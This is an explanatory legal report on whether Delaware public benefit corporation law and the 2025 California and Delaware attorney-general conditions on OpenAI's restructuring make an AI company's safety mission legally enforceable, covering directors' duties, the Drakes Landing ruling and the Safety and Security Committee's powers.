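# Can public benefit corporation charters and attorney-general conditions make AI safety missions legally enforceable?

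## What would turn an AI company's safety mission into a legal duty?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public good that directors must weigh along with stockholders' profits. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, first authorized PBCs in 2013. The law firm Weil says they have since gone "from niche legal curiosity to mainstream", with nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs publicly traded or about to be. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both run their businesses through PBCs, but OpenAI's is unusual because a charity controls it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to obtain safety commitments.

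An AI company's published safety promise is usually not legally binding. Unless a contract or statute gives the promise force, the company can rewrite or ignore it without committing a legal wrong. The corporate form and the commitments both bear on this problem.

OpenAI has two published safety policies, and the one backed by legal penalties makes a weaker commitment to outside testing. The older policy, the Preparedness Framework, describes how OpenAI decides that a model is safe to release and commits it to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California statute on advanced AI, and with European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two. A breach of the newer policy exposes OpenAI to penalties under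 SB 53, but on outside testing that policy states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If an engineer learned that OpenAI had tested a model with no outsiders involved, the company would have broken its promise in the older policy but, on the face of it, done nothing unlawful under the newer one. She may therefore have no violation of law to report to a state official.

A promise can be unlawful simply because it misleads the public, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in autumn 2026, rests partly on that theory. But the wrong in such a case is the deception, so a company that never made the promise, or withdrew it in time, would not have committed it.

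### Charters, duties and the people who can sue

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state. The charter is formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles of incorporation in California. It sets out the company's purpose and the rights attached to its shares. Directors generally cannot change it without a stockholder vote, so a mission in the charter is harder to drop than one stated only on the company's website.

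The word is a trap in OpenAI's case, because the company also publishes a statement of principles under the title "OpenAI Charter", which is not a charter in the legal sense. It contains a well-known pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. By AGI OpenAI means a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the pledge would legally bind the business only if it stood in the certificate of incorporation, and it does not. (OpenAI did agree with the two attorneys general that the business would adopt the document as its principles, which is a different kind of commitment.)

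Directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty, which bars them from using their position for their own ends, and care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The type of organization affects to whom they owe these duties. In an ordinary business corporation, they owe them to the corporation and its stockholders. At the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, they owe them to the nonprofit itself, its mission and its public beneficiaries, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. A Delaware public benefit corporation falls between the two. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit in the charter. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they owe no duty to any member of the public on account of that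 person's interest in the benefit.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. When directors neglect their duties, the injured party is normally the corporation, but the same directors decide whether it sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Delaware lets stockholders bring such suits over a PBC's balancing duty only if they have a sizeable stake.

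A charity has no stockholders, and it must use the property it receives for its charitable purpose. California's courts read "charitable purpose" broadly, to include education, health, the relief of poverty and most things that benefit a community. California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* explains that a board that no longer wants to run a charity may dissolve it but cannot take back the assets, which must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

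The people a charity exists to help are often too many and too scattered to go to court, so the state's attorney general acts for them. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice described the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries and identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar power under a supervision statute that also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

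### Two meanings of "public benefit corporation"

In California, a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit, whereas in Delaware it is a for-profit company. Most of California's registered nonprofit corporations take this form. Nobody may organize one for private gain, and it cannot pay profits or dividends to anyone. California also has a for-profit form similar to Delaware's, called a "benefit corporation". According to the California Attorney General's guide, benefit corporations answer to their shareholders, while charities face wider public accountability, including oversight by the attorney general.

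The California memorandum uses "public benefit corporation" in two senses in its first two recitals. In the first, OpenAI's commercial arm becomes "a newly formed for-profit public benefit corporation". In the second, the attorney general is responsible for protecting "assets held by charitable trusts and public benefit corporations", where the phrase means charities. The second recital identifies OpenAI's nonprofit, not its business, as the body under supervision. Any influence the attorney general's charity powers give over the business comes through the nonprofit that controls it. OpenAI and both attorneys general use the abbreviation "PBC" only for the Delaware for-profit type.

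### OpenAI's path to October 2025

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It had no products and relied on donations, which came to about $137 million in cash plus computing credits. By 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give.

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose "primary fiduciary obligation" was to the aims of the OpenAI Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came before their financial stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion despite these terms, which were strong on paper.

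Five years later the company wanted much more capital, and investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and hire a staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October after news of the plan, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

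The plan would have changed who could hold the business accountable. Not For Private Gain argued that once the nonprofit lost control of the company, the attorneys general would no longer be able to oversee it, and only shareholders would have any recourse if the new PBC grossly disregarded its mission. Attorneys general supervise charities, so a business that a charity no longer controls is largely outside their supervision, whatever mission its charter names.

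In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, which Fortune (2025) described as "reversing course". In the announcement (OpenAI, 2025), the company's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a PBC and drop the limits on investors' returns.

OpenAI and Bonta's office agreed to final terms in the California memorandum, dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) the next day. The commitments in the two documents (together, the 2025 conditions) cover control of the business, safety decisions and reporting to the states. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described them as concessions won through extensive negotiation. He told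 Fortune that his office would not go to court to oppose the plan. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced on 28 October that the restructuring was complete.

### The structure that resulted

OpenAI now has two tiers. The upper tier is the OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, listed in the 2025 documents under its old name, OpenAI, Inc. The lower tier is OpenAI Group, the PBC that builds and sells the models. Both have the same mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

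At closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. A 26% holder cannot ordinarily choose a company's board, but the Foundation also owns a special class of stock, the Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove directors, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

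The Foundation's second means of control is its Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors with authority to require safeguards or halt a model's release. OpenAI Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

Not For Private Gain worried that the OpenAI Foundation's warrant gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when the public would be better off with caution. The warrant is a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), reported that the Foundation's rights to OpenAI shares were valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

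The other is the overlap between the boards. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year, counted 11 Foundation directors. Only Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were not also on the company's board. The other nine owe different duties when they meet as the charity's board than when they meet as the company's. If they are more loyal to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors is worth very little, because they would be supervising themselves.

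### Four tests

Whether a safety mission has legal force depends on four separate questions.

1. **Does a duty exist?** A statute, a charter term or a contract has to oblige some identifiable person or company to do something, or to refrain from it.
2. **Can someone enforce it?** At least one person or official needs standing to bring the claim. It helps if they also have a reason to.
3. **Is there a remedy?** A court has to be able to order something that matters, such as stopping a release, removing a director or making someone pay.
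4. **Can a person who sees a breach report it to the state with protection?** The legal term is a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Whistleblower statutes commonly protect reports about violations of law, so a weak answer to the first question can spoil this one as well.

A promise can pass the first test but fail the others. For example, imagine that no charity controls a Delaware PBC whose charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. With a rival about to launch, the board hears a full briefing on the risks and votes to release a new model before the safety team has finished testing it. An engineer who owns a few thousand shares believes the directors gave safety no serious weight.

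Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors to balance the public benefit against profit. But the engineer cannot enforce this duty, because section 367 reserves such suits for plaintiffs who together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A member of the public who fears the model cannot sue either, and the attorney general cannot supervise the company as a charity because it isn't one. If a large investor did sue, the case would probably end without a remedy. Under the safe harbor in section 365(b), a director has met the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that listened to the briefing and then chose speed would have a good chance of meeting that test.

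The engineer can still write to the attorney general, but she would be reporting a decision that Delaware law probably permits. If the company then fired her, she would have to persuade a court that her letter disclosed a violation of law.

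## What must the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation do?

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law contain its rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). On points those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same rules as other Delaware corporations. Its stockholders elect the board, vote on mergers and approve changes to the charter.

None of the eight sections mentions the attorney general, so they give that office no power to demand a report from the company or to sue over a neglected mission.

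### What the charter has to contain

Under section 362, a PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect can be of almost any kind, including scientific, technological, educational or environmental, so safe AI development would easily qualify.

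Section 362 sets no standard for how precise the named benefit must be. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) examines the charters of 14 Delaware PBCs, the four then listed on a stock exchange and the ten largest with venture capital. Fisch and Solomon concluded that most of the purposes were too vague to matter legally. For example, the insurer Lemonade aims to be "the world's most loved insurance company", and they could not tell whose love the company sought.

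An AI company's charter can have the same weakness. If it names only "AI that benefits humanity", a court has little to judge a release decision against. The court would have much more to go on if the charter named the completion of particular safety tests.

### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) assigns no weights to the three interests that directors must balance: the stockholders' money, the people the company materially affects and the named public benefit. According to the legal reference service Practical Law (2020), the public benefit has no priority over the directors' wider obligations. A board can therefore consider safety seriously and still put revenue first. (OpenAI Group's mission-only rule for safety and security questions departs from this default.)

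Directors can weigh a safety risk in their balancing even if the charter doesn't mention safety, because the people a model might injure are people the company materially affects. But under section 365(b), which also contains the safe harbor, directors owe those people no duty.

Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. This rule matters at AI companies, where directors may hold shares that would gain value from a fast launch.

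Two other provisions of Delaware law can limit what directors have to pay. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. Section 145 lets a company cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of those two provisions. Such a director could breach section 365(a) by never considering the public benefit and still owe no damages if the charter has the usual clause. A stockholder could still ask a court to order the company to do something or stop doing it, because the clause covers only damages.

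Founders can reverse this rule, since section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A charter could state that a failure to balance counts as bad faith, which would put the directors' own money at risk. It might also make directors harder to recruit. Listed companies have shown little interest in such terms. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann 2024) examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. None of the charters made it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission.

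### What directors must report

Every notice of a stockholder meeting has to mention that the company is a PBC. At least once every two years, section 366 also requires the company to send its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has to cover:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards it has adopted for measuring progress
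- facts about the company's success, based on those standards
- an assessment of that success

The board writes both the objectives and the standards, so a company could report accurately against an easy test. It could name "publish safety research" as its objective and count papers, without mentioning how often it released a model before finishing testing.

The statement goes only to stockholders, so an engineer who owns a few shares of her employer should receive it, but a journalist or customer has no right to see it. The charter or bylaws can require the company to publish the statement, issue it more often or use an outside standard, but Delaware law does not. Many other states are stricter, with requirements that include outside evaluations and public annual reports, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming*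 (2020).

### What changed in 2020

Before 2020, it was harder for a PBC to abandon its public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two thirds of the outstanding voting stock to approve deleting or amending the benefit. The same threshold applied to a merger that would leave stockholders with shares in a company without that benefit.

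The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) cut the stockholder vote a PBC needs to become an ordinary corporation from two-thirds of its outstanding shares to a simple majority. The board must also agree. Stockholders who want to keep the mission now need half the votes to block a change, rather than just over a third. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at closing would not have been enough under either rule, so its ability to protect the mission depends on special terms in OpenAI Group's charter.

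A company can restore the old threshold or set a higher one in its charter, because section 102(b)(4) permits it to require a larger vote for any corporate action. Few companies do this to protect their mission. Dammann found that only four of the 19 listed PBCs required a larger vote to give up PBC status. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger vote to protect other parts of their charters, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a requirement.

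The 2020 act also made it easier to become a PBC. It cut the vote required for conversion from two thirds to a majority and ended a special appraisal right, which had let some objecting stockholders ask a court to value their shares so they could be paid in cash. The act also added the present rules on stock ownership and bad faith to section 365(c), and clarified that the minimum shareholding for a suit over balancing applies to every kind of lawsuit. A nonprofit without stock still cannot merge with a PBC.

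### The first court decision

No Delaware court had ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026. On that day Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed a suit by stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. The stockholders challenged the price of a rescue deal and did not claim that MPower had neglected its students, but Cook still had to decide what the statute requires of directors. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, Cook assumed that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

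MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and its attempt to raise money from new investors had failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of the common stock and had lent the company nearly $109 million. They offered $20 million in new financing, with a right to convert the old debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. After conversion, the funds would own nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

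The two MPower directors whom Tilden Park had chosen did not vote on the initial terms. The board then handed the decision to a committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, to look for a deal that would dilute the other stockholders less. According to the complaint, Gordian failed to approach several obvious lenders and turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The company's lawyer had recommended a vote and the chief executive agreed, but the committee approved the deal on 28 March 2025 without one.

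Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued the three committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the two funds for aiding and abetting the breach.

#### Why the directors did not have to get the best price

At an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders. This rule comes from *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Courts also review such sales more closely than everyday business decisions, under a standard called enhanced scrutiny. Both sides appeared to accept that *Revlon* would have applied to MPower's deal if the company had not been a PBC.

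Cook distinguished directors' duties from how closely a court reviews whether they met them. The directors of a PBC have no duty to pursue the best price, because that duty would conflict with the statute, which requires them to weigh other interests too. A court might still apply a modified form of closer review, asking whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

Soon after Delaware created the PBC, *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014) suggested a different compromise, which Cook cites. Under it, a court might test whether directors had obtained a reasonable total value, but defer to them on how to divide it between stockholders and the public. The safe harbor was enough to end the case, so Cook did not choose a version of the closer check.

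#### How the safe harbor ended the case

The plaintiffs had to state facts suggesting that the committee's decision fell outside section 365(b). They conceded that the committee members were disinterested, which left two requirements.

One requirement was that the decision be informed, a word the statute does not define. Under the lenient reading, directors fail this requirement only if they are grossly negligent, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to reckless. The plaintiffs admitted that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Under the stricter reading, directors fail if their efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable. Cook found that the plaintiffs lost under this reading too, because PBC directors have to inform themselves about three interests and the complaint criticized only the search for a better deal, which concerned the stockholders' money.

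The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing. But they made the argument in a brief, when it belonged in the complaint, and they offered no facts to support it. They had not used Section 220 of the corporation law, which lets stockholders seek a company's books and records before they sue.

Under the remaining requirement, a decision failed only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Cook treated this as a test for waste, which under Delaware law requires that a company receive essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower had received money it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste.

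The claim against the funds failed too. Directors inside the safe harbor are "deemed to satisfy" their duties, so there was no breach for the funds to aid. Other Delaware protections only limit the remedies against directors, so a claim against outsiders who helped them may survive. An investor who pressed an AI company to rush a release would therefore benefit from section 365(b) along with the board.

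The decision also shows how an investor can gain the power to end a company's mission without any litigation over the mission. Once the funds converted their debt, they would have far more than the majority of votes needed to approve removing MPower's PBC status.

#### What the court left open

Cook's decision comes from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with it. The decision also leaves several questions open, including whether enhanced scrutiny applies to the sale of a PBC and how careful a director must be to count as informed.

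The reach of section 365(c) is also uncertain. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. Yet section 365(c) seems to block that argument when no director has a conflict. The defendants had not relied on the provision, so Cook did not rule on it.

For a safety mission, the most important uncertainty is whether a plaintiff must allege that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests or any one of them. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege a failure to become informed "as to the three interests". If that means all three, directors who studied the revenue forecasts carefully and ignored safety could still count as informed. The MPower plaintiffs alleged neglect of one interest and lost, which fits this reading. On the other hand, it is hard to see how a board can balance an interest it knows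 nothing about. No court has yet applied the rule to a complaint about a neglected mission.

### A release over the safety team's objection

Suppose a PBC's charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. The safety team asks for a month's delay to finish testing whether a new model helps people break into computer networks. The finance team estimates that waiting would cost $50 million. The board votes to release the model on schedule.

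| Requirement | Facts that keep the decision inside the safe harbor | Facts that could take it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Directors read the team's request, question its head, and consider the possible harm to outsiders as well as the lost revenue. | Directors know that testing is unfinished but refuse to see the results or hear from the team. |
| Disinterested | Directors own company stock that may rise after the launch. | The deciding directors will each receive a large personal payment only if the model ships that week. |
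| Not beyond sound judgment | The release brings in revenue and customers. | The company gets essentially nothing in return for the release. |

A critic has the best chance in the first row, though not a very good one. A product launch is not a sale of control, so a court would probably ask only whether the directors were grossly negligent, and a rushed half-hour briefing might well be enough to show that they were not. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. Those minutes would protect the directors in our example. If the minutes contained only a sales forecast, a stockholder who obtained them under section 220 would have the kind of evidence that the MPower plaintiffs lacked.

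Management might also have hidden the team's request from the board. Directors must inform themselves of material information reasonably available to them, so they could still be adequately informed if they had no reason to ask. The executive who hid the request would be in a weaker position, because section 365(b) protects directors and does not mention officers.

The third row is of little use to someone worried about public safety, because waste depends on what the company receives. A release that earns $50 million and exposes a million strangers to attack is not waste in that sense, however reckless it looks. A court could read "ordinary, sound judgment" more broadly in a case about physical danger, but none has had occasion to.

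A stockholder who got past the safe harbor and had enough shares to sue would still need to prove a breach of duty. If the directors had no conflict, section 365(c) and the usual charter clause would probably rule out damages for a failure to balance, leaving the stockholder to ask for a court order. An order made after the release might come too late, especially if users could already download the model. The directors would face a more serious risk of liability if they knew the release also broke a safety statute, because a charter cannot excuse them from damages for a knowing violation of law.

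If the board grants the month's delay and an investor sues over the lost $50 million, the safe harbor protects that decision on the same terms.

### Permission or obligation?

This protection for cautious boards is the clearest legal benefit of PBC status, although directors of ordinary corporations already have much of the same freedom. Dammann points out that even scholars who believe Delaware law puts stockholders first accept that boards have wide latitude to help other groups. An ordinary board need only explain that its decision serves stockholders in the long run, which is easy to do for a month of testing to avoid a disaster.

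The difference is much larger when a company is for sale. If the directors of an ordinary AI company decide to sell control, they must seek the highest price, even if the winning bidder plans to dismiss the safety team. After *Drakes Landing*, PBC directors may accept a lower price from a buyer who would keep the team.

PBC directors "can and must balance", according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). That accurately describes section 365(a), but the duty is hard to enforce because a court is so unlikely to find a breach. The law professor Michael Dorff calls benefit corporation laws good tools for reinforcement but poor ones for enforcement. Joo (2026), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, agrees but is more pessimistic, arguing that at best the statutes enable and facilitate responsible behavior.

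PBC status could still change what companies do even if no one sues. *A Strong First Step*, a 2026 article in the *Southwestern Law Review*, describes two ways this might happen. Reporting gives companies that take it seriously a regular occasion to review past decisions, and publicly committing to PBC status helps build a culture around the mission. At an AI company, a safety team might find it easier to get the board's attention if the board has to report on safety every two years.

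Few benefit corporations appear to file the reports that the law requires. Fisch and Solomon collected earlier studies of compliance in various states. One study put compliance at 8 to 10%, and another found that only one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations had posted its report online. In more recent work, most rates were still well below 20%. Reporting requirements cannot prompt much reflection if companies do not write the reports. Outsiders would struggle to do such a count in Delaware, where companies need not publish the statement.

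Fisch and Solomon also doubt that investors will push companies towards their missions. Only stockholders can replace the board, and share prices mostly reflect expected earnings, so directors of a listed PBC face much the same pressure as other directors. Large funds have duties to their own clients, so they are unlikely to sue to move money from profits to the mission. Fisch and Solomon think a PBC's commitment is only as strong as its stockholders' willingness to put social value ahead of profit.

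Dammann's data support part of this argument. Dammann compared the listed PBCs with ordinary corporations of similar size that had been public for as long. The two groups had similar boards and similar ratings from firms that score companies on environmental and social performance. PBC charters also limited stockholder lawsuits just as much as the charters of ordinary corporations did.

But Dammann also found signs of commitment. B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental records, had certified 12 of the 19 PBCs or their operating subsidiaries. Nine had share classes with unequal votes, which can shield a founder who cares about the mission from other investors. Sixteen of the 19 had at least one of these devices or a supermajority vote requirement. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to put protective terms in their charters,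 so Dammann advises legislators to wait before tightening the rules.

These findings cover the charters, boards and ratings of only 19 companies, so they do not show whether a PBC board has ever delayed a product that an ordinary board would have released. On the present evidence, I would give more weight to who holds the votes than to PBC status. Unequal voting shares protect a mission only while the person holding them believes in it. OpenAI's Class N shares are a similar arrangement, except that a charity holds them instead of a founder.

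## What did California and Delaware require of OpenAI in 2025?

By default, the directors of a Delaware PBC may put revenue ahead of safety as long as they have weighed both. In May 2025 OpenAI said the company it was planning would likewise have to consider both its shareholders and the mission. The group Not For Private Gain objected in a letter that month, arguing that the directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the new company's charter changed the default. The 2025 conditions changed the default, but only for safety and security issues.

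The conditions are in a memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and the Foundation, and in a statement by Delaware Attorney General Jennings. The first 21 of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs contain the commitments. OpenAI Group did not sign the memorandum, even though most of these commitments concern OpenAI Group's conduct. In the Delaware statement, Jennings announced that she would not object to the restructuring and listed the commitments she had secured in return.

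Nineteen of California's 21 commitments have a Delaware counterpart, based on Not For Private Gain's side-by-side listing of the paragraph numbers. The two exceptions are a promise to keep both headquarters in California and a paragraph about the Foundation's charitable assets in the state.

### Control of the company

Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation controls OpenAI Group for as long as it holds the Class N shares. The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up those shares, so the Foundation keeps control only as long as its board chooses to.

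Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend Article III of its charter, which states the mission
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote for directors, with some exceptions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder more than others

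Not For Private Gain cites Article III for the mission-only clause too, so the other stockholders could not remove that clause without the Foundation's consent, however small the Foundation's ordinary stake.

All six approvals concern the company's structure. Outside safety and security, the Foundation has no veto over OpenAI Group's budget, products or lobbying. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the business and could have decided any of these matters.

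### The mission and the OpenAI Charter

Paragraph 3 gives OpenAI Group the same mission as the Foundation. The Foundation's mission, as stated in its certificate of incorporation, remains in place "as of the Recapitalization". That phrase covers the day of the restructuring and does not forbid a later change. California would probably learn of such a change, because the two missions must match and paragraph 19 requires notice of any change to OpenAI Group's mission.

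In California's paragraph 4, OpenAI clearly promises to publish its Charter but only implies that it will follow the Charter's principles. Jennings's summary described OpenAI Group as using those principles to carry out its mission, and a lawyer in her office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But under paragraph 4, the company "will" publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI and OpenAI kept racing, California would have to argue that this wording committed OpenAI to stop.

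Paragraphs 5 and 6 mostly restate charity law. The Foundation's directors must support the mission, act with loyalty and care, and make the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose.

### How the mission-only clause works

Paragraph 8 describes a term in OpenAI Group's charter that requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The Delaware version has nearly the same wording.

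Both documents describe the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts a company's board in charge of its business unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore limit the board's powers or give some of them to other people. OpenAI Group's charter limits what directors may take into account, replacing the three-way balance of section 365(a) with a single consideration.

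If a board had to choose between a month of extra safety tests and $50 million in revenue, the directors of an ordinary PBC could listen to the safety team and then choose the money. The clause bars OpenAI Group's directors from weighing the $50 million as a benefit to stockholders. Board minutes showing that the directors had considered the lost revenue would help protect them at an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI Group the same minutes would be evidence that they had broken the charter.

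A careful board could still reach the same decision on other grounds. OpenAI has argued for years that it cannot pursue its mission without enormous capital. Its directors could reason that revenue serves the mission because it pays for research, or that a delay would give the lead to a more reckless competitor. The clause clearly stops directors from treating investors' returns as a goal, but it is much less clear whether it stops them from treating the company's income as a means to the mission.

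The clause might also conflict with the PBC statute. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three interests and, unlike section 365(c), makes no exception for what a charter provides. An investor who lost money because of a delayed release could argue that a charter cannot override a statutory duty. The Foundation could reply that section 141(a) lets charters change a board's powers, and that investors accepted these terms when they took their shares. No court has decided the question. If a court accepted the investor's argument, directors would again have to balance the three interests. The safe harbor would still protect a board that chose to delay, but a board that chose speed could no longer be held to the clause's stricter rule.

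#### Which decisions are covered?

The clause applies only to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", a phrase neither attorney general fully defined. The two documents specify only that it includes everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, along with the company board's decisions on the same matters.

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator, co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement on the deal. A week after the restructuring, he said on *OpenAI*, a podcast from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the committee at least arguably decides for itself what falls within its remit. If so, it can bring a disputed decision under the mission-only clause just by taking it up.

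Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a safety issue however the clause is read. Halving the safety team's computing budget looks like one too, but a board could call it a financial decision. Not For Private Gain regretted that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law to protect its revenue. In September 2026 the group was still asking OpenAI how it read the phrase and whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

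The clause is also a rule for directors, but engineers and managers make most of an AI company's everyday safety decisions, such as how to isolate a model during a test, and many of those decisions never reach the board.

### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

A corporation's board committee normally has no authority over another corporation. This mattered less when the nonprofit ran the whole business. After the restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee needed a legal basis for telling OpenAI Group what to do.

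Part of the committee's authority comes from a written consent that every member of the nonprofit's board approved on 15 September 2024. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum quotes one line of the consent, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls. The line covers both developing and deploying models. OpenAI had not published the rest of the consent by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

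Oversight alone does not include a veto, so paragraph 9 also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The benchmark is therefore the committee's practice before October 2025, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI must promptly give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, but it does not have to publish them.

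The committee's most concrete power, set out in paragraph 11, is to require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where the "applicable risk thresholds" would allow the release. Those thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

Suppose a model scores just below the level at which OpenAI would add protections against cyberattacks. The company's policy would allow its release. The committee could still hold it back, perhaps because it thought the testers had been rushed, and OpenAI Group could not release the model on the grounds that it had passed.

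Paragraph 11 does not mention halting a model's training or its use inside the company. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, guessed that the committee could probably prevent training as well, and the reference to model development in the 2024 consent supports that view. But the committee would have to infer that power. This ambiguity is significant because a model can do damage before its release.

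In November 2025 the committee had four members:

- Zico Kolter, its chair, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general with experience in cybersecurity
- Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony

Paragraph 10 requires only the chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board. He can observe all of that board's meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The other three sat on both boards. The mission-only clause eases their conflict somewhat, because it directs them to the same mission in either role when they decide a safety question. It does not remove the personal and commercial pressure against blocking a product worth billions of dollars.

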